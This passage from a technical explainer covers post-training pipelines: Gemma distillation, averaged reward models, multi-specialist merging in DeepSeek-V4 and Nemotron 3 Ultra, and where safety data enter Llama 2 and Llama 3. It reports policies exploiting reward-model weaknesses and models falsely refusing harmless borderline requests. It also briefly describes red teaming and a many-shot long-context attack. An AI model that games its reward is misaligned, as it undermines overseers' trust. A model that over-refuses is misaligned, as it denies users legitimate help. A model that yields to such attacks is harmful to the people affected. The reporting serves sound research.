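| Learned reward | A reward model about ten times the policy's size | Several reward models, averaged into one |
| Verifiable rewards | None mentioned | Code execution, correct answers in mathematics |
| Post-training data | English text | Many languages, with images for most sizes |

### Gemma 2's sequence

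Google began with SFT on real and synthetic prompts, and the teacher wrote most of the responses. Like Nvidia, Google took prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but it left out the chatbots' answers. It filtered the synthetic data to remove personal information, unsafe text, duplicates and responses in which a model misidentified itself. It also included examples of hedging, refusing and attributing claims to the supplied text. These examples made the models more factual without lowering their scores on other measures.

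The teacher also supplied target probabilities for text the student had generated. Google then used reinforcement learning from human feedback on the same prompts as in SFT, with a new reward model designed for longer conversations. Meta had started Llama 2's reward models from chat models so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model ten times the policy's size may also detect mistakes that the policy can't, although *Gemma 2* doesn't compare reward models of different sizes.

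Finally, Google averaged the models it had obtained after each phase, including models from runs with different settings.

### Distillation on the student's own text

For one teacher, on-policy distillation minimises the average of this loss over prompts x and responses y that the student writes:

L = Σₜ D(q(·|x, y₍<t₎), π(·|x, y₍<t₎))

Here q gives the teacher's probabilities for the next token, π gives the student's, and y₍<t₎ is the response before token t. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is usually the forward or reverse KL divergence. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, treat the choice of D as separate from the choice of where the training text comes from.

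Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The teacher writes "It's", "Canberra" and a full stop, while the student writes "It's", "Sydney" and a full stop. The table compares SFT on the teacher's response with on-policy distillation on the student's, using KL(student ‖ teacher). It assumes two options at each position.

| Text so far | Options | Teacher | Student | SFT loss | On-policy loss |
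|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "It's" / another word | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| "It's" | "Canberra" / "Sydney" | 95% / 5% | 40% / 60% | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| "It's Canberra" | full stop / comma | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% | 0.05 | not visited |
| "It's Sydney" | full stop / comma | 30% / 70% | 95% / 5% | not visited | 0.96 |

Both methods make "Canberra" more likely. Only on-policy distillation trains the student on what to do after writing "Sydney", where the teacher gives a higher probability to a comma, which leaves room for a correction. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker would also train on the student's response, but it would give the whole response a single low reward that doesn't show where the mistake is.

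Recovering from mistakes matters more in longer responses. If a student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each token and recovers immediately, a 100-token response contains 0.1 bad tokens on average. If a mistake makes every later token bad too, the average is about 5. In that case, the average grows roughly with the square of the response length, as in a worst-case result on imitation learning that Song and Zheng cite. Training on the student's own text improves on this worst case, provided that the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. Even a capable teacher can give misleading probabilities after a mistaken passage.

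The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters when a small student can't match the teacher exactly. Putting the teacher first trains the student to cover every response the teacher might give, even if the student also gives some probability to poor responses in between. If the student comes first, it tends to concentrate on a few responses that are likely under the teacher.

Some versions save computation by scoring only the token that the student wrote. For "Sydney", the signal would be ln(0.05/0.60), or −2.48. This makes "Sydney" less likely, but doesn't identify "Canberra" as the replacement. "Canberra" benefits here because the student already gives it a 40% chance. According to Song and Zheng, an alternative to which the student gives almost no probability gains little directly from such an update.

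During Gemma 3's pre-training, Google sampled 256 tokens at each position according to the teacher's probabilities. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* doesn't specify the divergence or the number of tokens sampled per position for post-training.

Google's clearest evidence for distillation also comes from pre-training. Google trained two 2B models on 500 billion tokens each, one from scratch and one with a 7B teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, and the other averaged 60.3. This comparison isolates the teacher's contribution, but the student did not generate the text it trained on.

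A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. In Google's experiments for Gemma 3, a student learned more from the smaller of two teachers in short training runs and more from the larger one in long runs. Song and Zheng describe a scaling study in which, at a fixed student size and training budget, improving the teacher eventually made the student worse. These experiments used pre-training data, so their results may not apply to choosing a teacher for post-training.

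### Averaged reward models and policies

Gemma 3's reinforcement learning uses improved versions of three methods, WARM, WARP and BOND, though the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* doesn't describe the improvements.

WARM stands for weight averaged reward models. The developer trains M reward models on human feedback and averages their parameters:

θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M

If the models started from the same checkpoint and have stayed close together, their scores vary almost linearly between them. The averaged model then gives roughly the average of their scores:

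r(x, y; θ_avg) ≈ (1/M) · Σ r(x, y; θₘ)

The averaged model gives much of the benefit of using M models but takes only as much compute as running one. If one of four models scores a response 2 points too high and the others score it correctly, their average score is only 0.5 points too high. A policy therefore gains less from exploiting one model's quirks, the problem that Bai and colleagues had measured.

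The benefit depends on how far the models make the same mistakes. If each model's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the error of the average has variance:

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Averaging four reward models reduces the error variance to 25% of a single model's if their errors are independent, or to 62.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the earlier example based on Llama 2-Chat, half the variance in reward scores was error, so only half of a selected response's apparent advantage was real. Averaging would raise that share to 80% with independent errors, or 62% with a correlation of 0.5. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same annotators.

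WARP, or weight averaged rewarded policies, applies averaging to policies from repeated reinforcement-learning runs. In its simplest form, averaging M policies that began from the same starting point gives:

θ_new = θ_start + (1/M) · Σ (θₘ − θ_start)

Suppose two runs each raise one parameter by 0.4 but move another by 0.3 in opposite directions. Averaging their parameters keeps the full 0.4 increase and cancels the opposing changes. The averaged model is also no further from the starting point than the runs are on average, which should help limit forgetting. But averaging also shrinks useful changes that appear in only one run.

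*Gemma 2* cites WARP for its model averaging. Meta also averaged model variants at each stage of Llama 3. Neither Google nor Meta published scores comparing the averaged models with the individual ones.

### Imitating the best of N

BOND trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling, so that a single response has the quality a developer would otherwise get by drawing N responses and keeping the best. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N sampling returns response y with probability:

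π_best(y|x) = P(score ≤ r(x, y))^N − P(score < r(x, y))^N

Both probabilities on the right-hand side refer to a single draw from the original policy. The formula takes the chance that none of the N responses scores above y and subtracts the chance that all of them score below it.

| Response | Original policy | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 34% |
| Fair | 30% | 53% |
| Poor | 60% | 13% |

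A policy that matched the last column would give a good response 34% of the time with one draw. The target depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. But if the reward model mistakenly ranks the poor response first, best-of-4 sampling returns that response 97% of the time.

Rejection sampling followed by SFT also moves a policy towards this distribution, because it minimises KL(best-of-N ‖ policy).

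Gemma 3 combines its averaged reward models with rewards for running code successfully and for matching known answers in mathematics. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* doesn't give the number of prompts, the length of training or the weight of each reward.

### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4

Google published a small comparison of each Gemma 2 model before and after instruction tuning, which shows the combined effect of all post-training stages. MMLU scores rose by 3.9 points for the 2B model and 1.0 for the others. Scores on MBPP, a test of basic programming, rose by 4.8 to 6.8 points. Google suspects that the tuned models are better at understanding formatted questions, so these gains may not reflect new knowledge or skill.

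Human ratings improved more clearly from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. Raters held conversations based on 500 scenarios, averaging about eight user turns each. They rated their satisfaction at 3.32 out of 5 for Gemma 1.1's 7B model, 3.64 for Gemma 2's 2B model and 4.20 for its 27B model. The 2B model scored higher than the older 7B model despite being smaller, though Google had changed both pre-training and post-training.

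Gemma 3 made its largest gains in mathematics:

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.6 | 75.6 | 89.0 |
| HiddenMath | 14.8 | 43.0 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 12.6 | 29.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.9 | 43.6 | 67.5 |
| Global MMLU-Lite (several languages) | 68.6 | 54.5 | 75.1 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 9.2 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

Google credits a new post-training recipe with much of the improvement in mathematics, chat, instruction following and multilingual ability. The results are consistent with this, since the new rewards included one for correct mathematical answers and factual recall barely changed. But Google also changed pre-training, using distillation for every Gemma 3 model after training Gemma 2 27B from scratch.

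The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* calls the new 4B model competitive with Gemma 2 27B. This is true in mathematics, where the 4B model is well ahead, but the 4B model trails by 13.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 14.1 on Global MMLU-Lite. A good teacher and checkable rewards seem to have compensated for the model's smaller size much better in mathematics than in broad knowledge.

On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models' answers, Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338 in March 2025, against 1220 for Gemma 2 27B. Under the standard Elo formula, this 118-point difference means people would prefer the newer model about 66% of the time.

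The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar post-training approach that adds a thinking mode. The next table compares the largest Gemma 4 model with its predecessor. Gemma 4 used thinking for every test except RULER.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 20.8 | 89.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.1 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 84.3 |
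| MMLU-Pro | 67.6 | 85.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 90.4 | 98.9 |
| Tau2 retail (tool use) | 6.6 | 86.4 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | 66.0 | 96.4 |

Thinking could account for much of the gain in mathematics and programming, where it also helped Qwen3-235B most. It can't explain Gemma 4's 30-point gain on RULER, which must come from other changes, such as those Google made to help the model handle long texts.

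People also preferred Gemma 4 31B to Gemma 3 27B. In June 2026, their Arena ratings were 1451 and 1366, a difference that implies people would prefer Gemma 4's response about 62% of the time. Gemma 3's rating had risen by 28 points since March 2025, so ratings from different dates aren't directly comparable.

None of the three reports gives scores after each post-training stage. The ablations for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 deal with architecture, pre-training and image processing, so they don't measure how much on-policy distillation, averaged reward models or BOND contributed.

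### Further training for DiffusionGemma

Google later used the finished Gemma 4 26B-A4B as the starting point for a faster model, which starts with a block of 256 random tokens and refines them together instead of writing one token at a time. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes two further stages, which used less than 10% as many tokens as the original model's training. SFT taught the model to recover clean text from a noisy block. Google then combined reinforcement learning with distillation of the sampling process to improve responses while reducing the number of refinement steps.

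DiffusionGemma takes about 12 passes to write each block, or roughly 20 tokens per pass, and writes about 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100. It keeps Gemma 4's thinking mode and can still write one token at a time with only a small loss of quality. Writing in blocks is faster but gives worse results than the original model.

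## Training specialists separately and merging them by distillation

Some developers train a specialist model for each domain, then use on-policy distillation to merge the specialists into one general student that learns from all of them. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia for Nemotron 3 Ultra and Xiaomi for MiMo-V2-Flash. Google's Gemma models instead learn from teachers much larger than themselves.

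### The trouble with one RL run for every domain

Nvidia first trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on all its domains together, with about 15 kinds of task ranging from mathematics to office work. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, adding domains dilutes the training signal for each one and makes them harder to balance. Each step used 512 prompts with 16 responses per prompt. An even split over 16 domains would give each one 32 prompts, whereas the chat specialist Nvidia trained later had 128 chat prompts per step.

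Domains can also pull the shared weights in different directions. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two domains' losses, and suppose a training step moves the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂), where η is small. The first domain's loss then changes by about:

ΔL₁ ≈ −η · (|g₁|² + g₁·g₂)

If |g₁|² is 1 and g₁·g₂ is −0.4, the first domain improves 40% less than it would if trained alone. If the second gradient were three times as long, the dot product would be −1.2, and the first domain would get worse.

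### Three ways to arrange the domains

One option is to accept the conflict and mix everything in one RL stage, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3.2. This can work well. Nemotron 3 Ultra's mixed stage raised its score on 10 of 11 benchmarks and lowered it by 0.6 points on the other.

Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade models and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 instead go through RL stages one after another. Each stage can use full batches and settings that suit its domain, but it can also overwrite what the model learned in an earlier stage, just as general SFT lowered Nemotron-4's coding score. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemotron-Cascade 2 and GLM-5 used distillation between stages to recover or combine abilities that had declined.

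The DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiMo-V2-Flash pipelines train the specialists in parallel. Each specialist has its own weights, so training one can't make another worse, and separate teams can work at the same time. The conflict between domains returns at the merge, when all the teachers train the same student.

### DeepSeek-V4's specialists

DeepSeek-AI kept most of DeepSeek-V3.2's pipeline but replaced the mixed RL stage with distillation. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, it fine-tuned the base model on that domain's data and then trained it with GRPO, using prompts and rewards designed for the domain.

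DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job, which could bias this training. If the chance of an interruption were 1 in 100,000 at each token, a 1,000-token response would finish without one 99% of the time, but a 100,000-token response only 37% of the time. If DeepSeek restarted interrupted responses from scratch, short ones would be overrepresented and the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model writes it and resumes interrupted responses from the last saved token.

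### Generative reward models

Unit tests and known answers cover only some of these domains. For the rest, developers have usually trained a scalar reward model, which scores a response with a single number. For V4, DeepSeek replaced this kind of model with a generative reward model, which can write out its reasoning about a response before scoring it. Kimi k1.5's answer checker had already proved more accurate when it reasoned this way.

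In DeepSeek-V4, the policy also evaluates responses against rubrics written for the task, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek-AI reports that this makes the scores robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations, but its account of the method includes no comparison with a scalar reward model.

Nvidia trained a separate judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat specialist, starting from Ultra's SFT checkpoint. It chose this checkpoint because it had noticed that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in their reward models, especially smaller reward models, and that a judge that reasons reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

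The judge scores two responses and ranks them. If Nvidia supplies principles, the judge evaluates the responses on each principle before giving an overall verdict. After every round of training, Nvidia tested the chat specialist for weaknesses and collected data to address them. Nvidia could also change the principles in response to those weaknesses without retraining the judge.

A policy can learn the quirks of a fixed judge, as Bai and colleagues found with ordinary reward models. When the policy is also the judge, its judging keeps up as it improves, but it may overlook the same errors it missed when writing. Moonshot trained Kimi K2's critic on checkable problems partly for this reason.

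### DeepSeek-V4's merge

DeepSeek-AI then trained one student on more than ten specialists by minimising:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i)

The student generates the responses, and wᵢ is the weight of specialist i. The formula is the single-teacher objective used for models such as Gemma 2 (with the student first in the divergence), summed over teachers.

In practice, the student learns mainly from the specialist relevant to the task, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem. If it learned equally from specialists with opposite predictions for the same text, those predictions would cancel out. For example, if there were only two possible tokens and two equally weighted specialists gave the first one probabilities of 90% and 10%, the student would match them best overall by giving it 50%.

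Many earlier systems scored only the token that the student wrote, which takes less compute. For a given piece of text, this produces the same update on average as comparing the full distributions, but with more noise. Suppose the specialist gives the best next word a 50% chance and the student gives it 2%. The student will write that word only about once in every 50 tries, so sampled-token training rarely scores it, but produces a large signal of ln(0.50/0.02), or about 3.2, when it does. Comparing the full distributions makes a small, steady correction on every try. DeepSeek-AI found that the noise often made training unstable, so it compares the models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

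That vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so a million-token response would require over 100 billion probabilities per teacher. DeepSeek stores only the output of each teacher's last hidden layer, a much shorter list of numbers, and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. It also sorts the training examples by teacher so that only one teacher's output layer is in a chip's memory at a time.

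DeepSeek-AI claims that this kind of merging practically avoids the losses common in weight averaging and mixed RL. The claim is hard to check for DeepSeek-V4 because the company's description of the pipeline gives no scores for the specialists, though Nvidia did publish scores for its own.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers

Nvidia's pipeline started with SFT, mostly on outputs from other developers' models, followed by the mixed RL stage. According to Nvidia's public training guide, also called *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, this stage ran for about 128 steps with a 49,152-token limit and about 50 more with a 65,536-token limit. The resulting model became the student.

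Nvidia also trained more than ten teachers with methods that varied by domain:

- The software-engineering teacher began with SFT of the base model on agent data. RL on single steps of a task followed, and then RL on whole tasks of up to 200 turns, with hidden tests deciding the reward. To stop it from finding the official fix, Nvidia deleted later versions of the code and blocked downloads from GitHub.
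- The search teacher learned from examples in which the agent cleared old search results when its context filled up.
- The instruction-following teacher also practised declining to answer when it was uncertain. Nvidia adjusted the reward during training to balance accuracy against made-up answers.
- The reasoning teacher had further SFT on 40 billion tokens, with the mathematics and science solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nvidia then ran RL on subjects such as sociology and the humanities, and the scores in mathematics and science improved too.

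In the guide's simplified version, the teacher depends on the type of task. The reasoning teacher handles mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and the software-engineering teacher also handles command-line tasks and some formatting.

### The warm-up

Nvidia's first attempts at merging worked poorly when a teacher's training differed greatly from the student's. Nvidia suspects that the student's responses were unlike what such a teacher had been trained on, making the teacher's probabilities unreliable. It therefore gave the student a brief round of SFT on the teachers' data before distillation.

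| Benchmark | Student | Merged without warm-up | Merged with warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal (professional work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE (very hard questions) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

On GDPVal and BrowseComp, most of the gain depended on the warm-up. Nvidia attributes this to better distillation, but the warm-up also trains the student on examples of the tasks. The search teacher got its skill from SFT, so the same kind of data could have taught the student directly. Scores for the student after the warm-up alone would separate the two effects, but Nvidia doesn't report them.

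### Two cycles of distillation

Nvidia then ran distillation with 1,024 prompts per step and one response per prompt. The mixed RL stage used 8,192 responses per step. Distillation needed far fewer because a teacher scores every token, whereas RL typically gives one reward for a whole response. Generating more responses per prompt during distillation brought no benefit.

The first cycle produced an improved general model. For the second cycle, Nvidia branched new teachers from that model and trained them further. It replaced the teachers for chat, conversational tool use, software engineering and office work, added one for competitive programming, and reused several others. The student from the mixed RL stage acted as the teacher in areas with no specialist.

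The last column shows how much of the gap between student and teacher the two cycles closed.

| Benchmark | SFT | Mixed RL (student) | First merge | Second merge | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPVal | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
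| TauBench Telecom (tool use) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| BrowseComp | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| HLE | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |
| OmniScience (avoiding made-up answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
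| IFBench (instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 117% |

The merged model beat the student before distillation on all 11 benchmarks but trailed the teachers on nine. It beat the teacher on Terminal Bench partly by doing better on data-science tasks, which Nvidia attributes to skills learned from the office-work teacher. If so, merging can transfer a skill from one domain to another.

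Merging worked best for agent tasks and instruction following, and worst for difficult reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes this to the source of each teacher's advantage. A student that sometimes makes the right tool call can learn from a teacher to make it more often. But the reasoning teacher's lead on HLE came partly from DeepSeek's solutions, which the student had never seen. If the student hardly ever writes that kind of reasoning, the teacher has nothing useful to score. The warm-up's small effect on HLE is consistent with this explanation, since Nvidia kept the warm-up too light to teach much new knowledge.

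The first cycle raised scores by 8.1 points on average and the second by 1.2. The LiveCodeBench score fell by a point in the second cycle, despite the new programming teacher. The table shows that merging improved the student, but Nvidia did not test whether continuing the mixed RL run with the computation it spent on the teachers would have raised scores more.

Nvidia also tried matching the teacher's full distribution, as DeepSeek did, or just its most likely tokens. Neither improved results, and both did consistently worse on some agent tasks. Nvidia suspects that a teacher's full distribution is noisier when the student's text is unfamiliar to the teacher. The full and sampled versions give the same average update when they use the same divergence, so the disagreement between the two developers may come from details such as clipping, or from using different divergences. Nvidia doesn't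 specify which divergence it used in the test. DeepSeek's teachers may also have been closer to their student. Neither developer published a controlled comparison that would show which explanation is right.

### The speed-up stage

The last stage makes Nemotron 3 Ultra faster without changing what it can do. The model has a small component that drafts several tokens ahead. The main model checks the draft in one pass and keeps the tokens it accepts, which is faster than generating them one at a time.

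The drafted tokens became less reliable the further ahead they were, because each one depends on earlier drafts and the drafting component had trained on cleaner inputs. Nvidia froze the main model and trained only the drafting component for 12,000 steps on the merged model's responses, with inputs more like those it receives in use. The average number of tokens accepted per pass rose from 4.39 to 4.58.

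### Performance outside the training data

Nvidia's table compares the student and teachers on the kinds of task the merge was meant to improve. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for losses on other kinds of task. They trained three mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B with GRPO, each on a different dataset, then distilled them back into the original Qwen3-8B.

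On GSM8K and MATH500, which were similar to the training problems, students with one teacher reached 97.1% of the teacher's score. On harder competition problems, they scored lower than Qwen3-8B had before any of this training.

| Training | Average change from Qwen3-8B on harder problems |
|---|---|
| RL on one dataset (the specialists) | −11.4 points |
| Distillation from one specialist | −8.6 |
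| Mixed RL on several datasets | −15.7 |
| Distillation from several specialists | −11.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | −3.0 |

Performance therefore fell less with merging than with mixed RL, but it still fell. Weaknesses inherited from the teacher can't fully explain the drop, because students also got worse when they learned from Qwen3-32B, which was generally better than Qwen3-8B on the harder problems.

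The sizes of the losses are less certain. Wang and colleagues put a benchmark in the "similar" group only if every specialist kept more than 97% of the original model's score. Any benchmark where a specialist clearly declined therefore went into the other group, which explains some of the average loss. The grouping does match problem difficulty, though, and a separate experiment with a 100-million-parameter model set the difficulty in advance. In that experiment, the student gained 93–96% as much as its teacher on problems of the length used in RL, but only 76–86% as much on longer ones.

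Wang and colleagues also tested whether a student could combine skills learned from different teachers. After training on code and on long documents, the student improved on both, but its score for coding over long documents stayed at 44%, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. After training on code and tool use, the student's score for fixing software bugs rose from 6.6% to 8.1%, compared with 9.8% for the teacher. These teachers were external models stronger than the student, so some gap is unsurprising. The lack of improvement on long-document coding is better evidence of a problem with merging.

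Mixed RL did better on that test, at 46%, though distillation scored higher on average across the combined tasks. In a small arithmetic experiment, mixed RL also overtook distillation on new combinations of operations. RL rewards correct answers, whereas distillation only trains the student to imitate its teachers, so it has no independent way to correct their mistakes.

The most effective fix was broader data. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the GSM8K problems with problems from a wider collection, the student of Qwen3-32B outscored the original Qwen3-8B on all five mathematics benchmarks. Another fix adds prompts from outside the specialist's domain and uses the original model as the teacher for those prompts. Adding coding prompts this way raised a mathematics student's AIME 2025 score from 60.8% to 67.5%, while its GSM8K score fell by only 0.2 points.

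Nvidia's pipeline already resembles both fixes. Its prompts cover many domains, and the earlier student acts as the teacher where there is no specialist, so the losses in Wang and colleagues' narrow experiments probably overstate those in Nemotron 3 Ultra. But size alone may not protect a model, because a smaller-scale test on a 235B Qwen3 model showed no sign that the problem shrinks as models grow.

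### Balance between capabilities

Merging can also favour some teachers over others. Song and Zheng warn that specialists that work well individually don't automatically produce a student with all their strengths. They treat balance between capabilities as a separate problem in their survey and list Open-MOPD as a representative study. Nemotron 3 Ultra's results are uneven in this way. The model closed 17% of the gap on HLE and 90% on TauBench.

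Response length is one possible source of imbalance. Nvidia's formula sums the signal over every token, so if agent responses average 20,000 tokens and chat responses 1,000, an equal number of prompts gives the agent teachers 20 times as many tokens to score. The developer can choose weights to compensate. Weights won't help where the student never writes anything a teacher can usefully reward, which is Nvidia's explanation for HLE.

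Chen and colleagues directly measured the conflict between two teachers. They started with models that had gained a speciality at the expense of general ability, then tried to restore that ability by distilling from both the original model and the specialist. The two teachers' gradients pointed in opposing directions for most of training, so they partly cancelled out. Many examples also contributed only weak signals that diluted the useful ones.

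Their method alternates between the teachers, with three updates from the general teacher for every one from the specialist. It also drops examples on which the student and teacher already largely agree, and doubles the signal from the remaining general examples. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Role-play: general | Role-play: speciality | Medicine: general | Medicine: speciality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
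| Original model | 53.4 | 30.9 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| Specialist | 30.9 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 54.5 |
| Ordinary merging | 43.8 | 42.9 | 42.3 | 54.8 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 49.1 | 45.0 | 45.8 | 54.7 |

Ordinary merging kept both models' specialist skills but restored only 57% of the role-play model's lost general ability and 10% of the medical model's. The medical model's IFEval score had fallen from 84.7 to 49.0, and ordinary merging left it at 48.1. The new method raised it to 59.9, still far below the original.

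Some of the improvement may come from a larger share of general prompts. In role-play, a version that mixed three general prompts with each specialist one, without alternating updates or selecting examples, averaged 46.1. In medicine, the same mix averaged 43.2, and alternating the updates raised this to 44.6.

Chen and colleagues worked with 4B and 8B models. They used public prompts because the original models' training data were unavailable. DeepSeek and Nvidia trained their own specialists and can draw prompts from the same data, so this problem should affect their merges less. The conflict between gradients could still arise, and neither developer reports measuring it.

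## Where safety training sits in the pipeline

Chen and colleagues' specialist models lost general abilities while training on a narrow domain, and a model trained to decline dangerous requests could lose that behavior in the same way. A developer that teaches safety early has to keep later stages from weakening it. Teaching safety at the end avoids this problem but leaves less training in which to do it. Developers differ on when to teach safety, and several use safety data at more than one stage.

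| Model | Where safety data enter | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | SFT, reward modelling, rejection sampling and PPO | A few thousand written demonstrations, plus preference data |
| Llama 3 | SFT and DPO | Not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last 400 steps of the final RL stage | 12,000 prompts |
| Kimi K2 | Joint RL stage | Not given |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT, mixed RL and distillation | About 135,000 SFT examples |

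### Safety in each round of Llama 2-Chat

Meta did not try to make the Llama 2 base models safe. It left toxic text in the pre-training data, partly so that the models would be better at tasks such as detecting hate speech. A classifier flagged about 0.2% of the documents as toxic. Meta also reports that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training, but gives no figures. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, 24.6% of the 70B base model's responses were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the finished chat model.

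Safety training began in SFT. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe responses, then wrote safe and helpful answers to them. The prompts covered criminal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice, like medical advice, and used tactics such as role play and false premises. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'.

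Annotators then compared several responses to each new adversarial prompt and chose the safest. Meta used these comparisons to train the safety reward model that supplied part of the PPO reward, and reused the prompts in rejection sampling and PPO. Meta also compared two intermediate checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts in this stage and one without. With the adversarial prompts, safety scores rose and fewer responses scored very low, while the distribution of helpfulness scores barely changed.

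Meta also used safety context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a safety instruction were always present. Let x be an adversarial prompt and s an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". The model writes a response y with the instruction in place, and Meta then trains it to give the same response without the instruction:

y is drawn from π(·|s, x), and the training loss is −ln π(y|x)

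Meta got higher safety scores when it wrote a separate instruction for each category of risk, with a template for the answer. But the method made some good answers worse, because the model relied too heavily on the instruction and gave vague warnings. Meta therefore added a new response to the training data only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. Meta applied the method only to adversarial prompts, because it caused more unnecessary refusals on ordinary ones.

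### More safety data and more false refusals

To find out how much safety data a model needs, Meta fine-tuned six versions of the Llama 2 base model. Each used the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety examples made up at most about a tenth of the mix.

As Meta added more safety data, the average safety score rose and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which Meta suspects was because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data. A developer with much less helpfulness data might therefore see a larger drop.

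As the amount of safety data grew, the model also refused legitimate requests more often, which the averages did not show. With all the safety data, it refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts. Meta had written these to sound dangerous but be harmless, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

The experiment is a controlled test of how much safety data to use, since only that amount changed. It doesn't test where in the pipeline to put the data, because every version was trained on both kinds of data together. Meta also scored the results with its own reward models, so some of the improvement may reflect those models' biases.

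Meta kept adding safety data as it found new weaknesses. More than 350 people took part in red teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave, and Meta used their conversations in later training. For the 7B model, successful attacks per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Each new candidate model resisted an average of 90% of the attacks that had worked in earlier exercises. Some of that resistance may be specific to attacks the model had already trained on, so the hourly rate is the better measure of general progress.

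### Llama 3's two error rates

For Llama 3, Meta tracked the violation rate, the share of responses that break its safety policy, and the false refusal rate. A model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero. Meta added adversarial and borderline prompts to both SFT and DPO, with helpful answers to the borderline ones. It used a higher share of borderline prompts in the most difficult risk areas, so that the model had to learn which requests were dangerous instead of reacting to alarming words.

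Meta used different data mixes for different model sizes because the 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to reach similar safety, and had more trouble keeping both error rates low. Meta also found that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity.

Safety pairs worked especially well in DPO when the two responses were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning their numerical representations had almost nothing in common. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO is less reliable on similar pairs.

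Meta found that safety training in English transferred poorly to some other languages, so it collected safety data for each language. Long contexts allowed an attack that fills the conversation with examples of unsafe answers. Meta added SFT examples in which the model behaves safely despite such a context. This greatly reduced violations, even with 256 unsafe examples, and had little or no effect on false refusals.

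Meta tested each language or capability with more than 4,000 prompts. Llama 3 405B had a much lower violation rate than the one open model in the comparison, but refused more harmless requests. The prompts are internal and Meta did not name the competing models, so outsiders cannot reproduce the comparison.

Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate 8B classifier that can check a user's prompt, the model's response or both. In English, checking only responses reduced violations by 75% and increased false refusals by 25%. Checking both reduced violations by 86% but increased false refusals by 102%.

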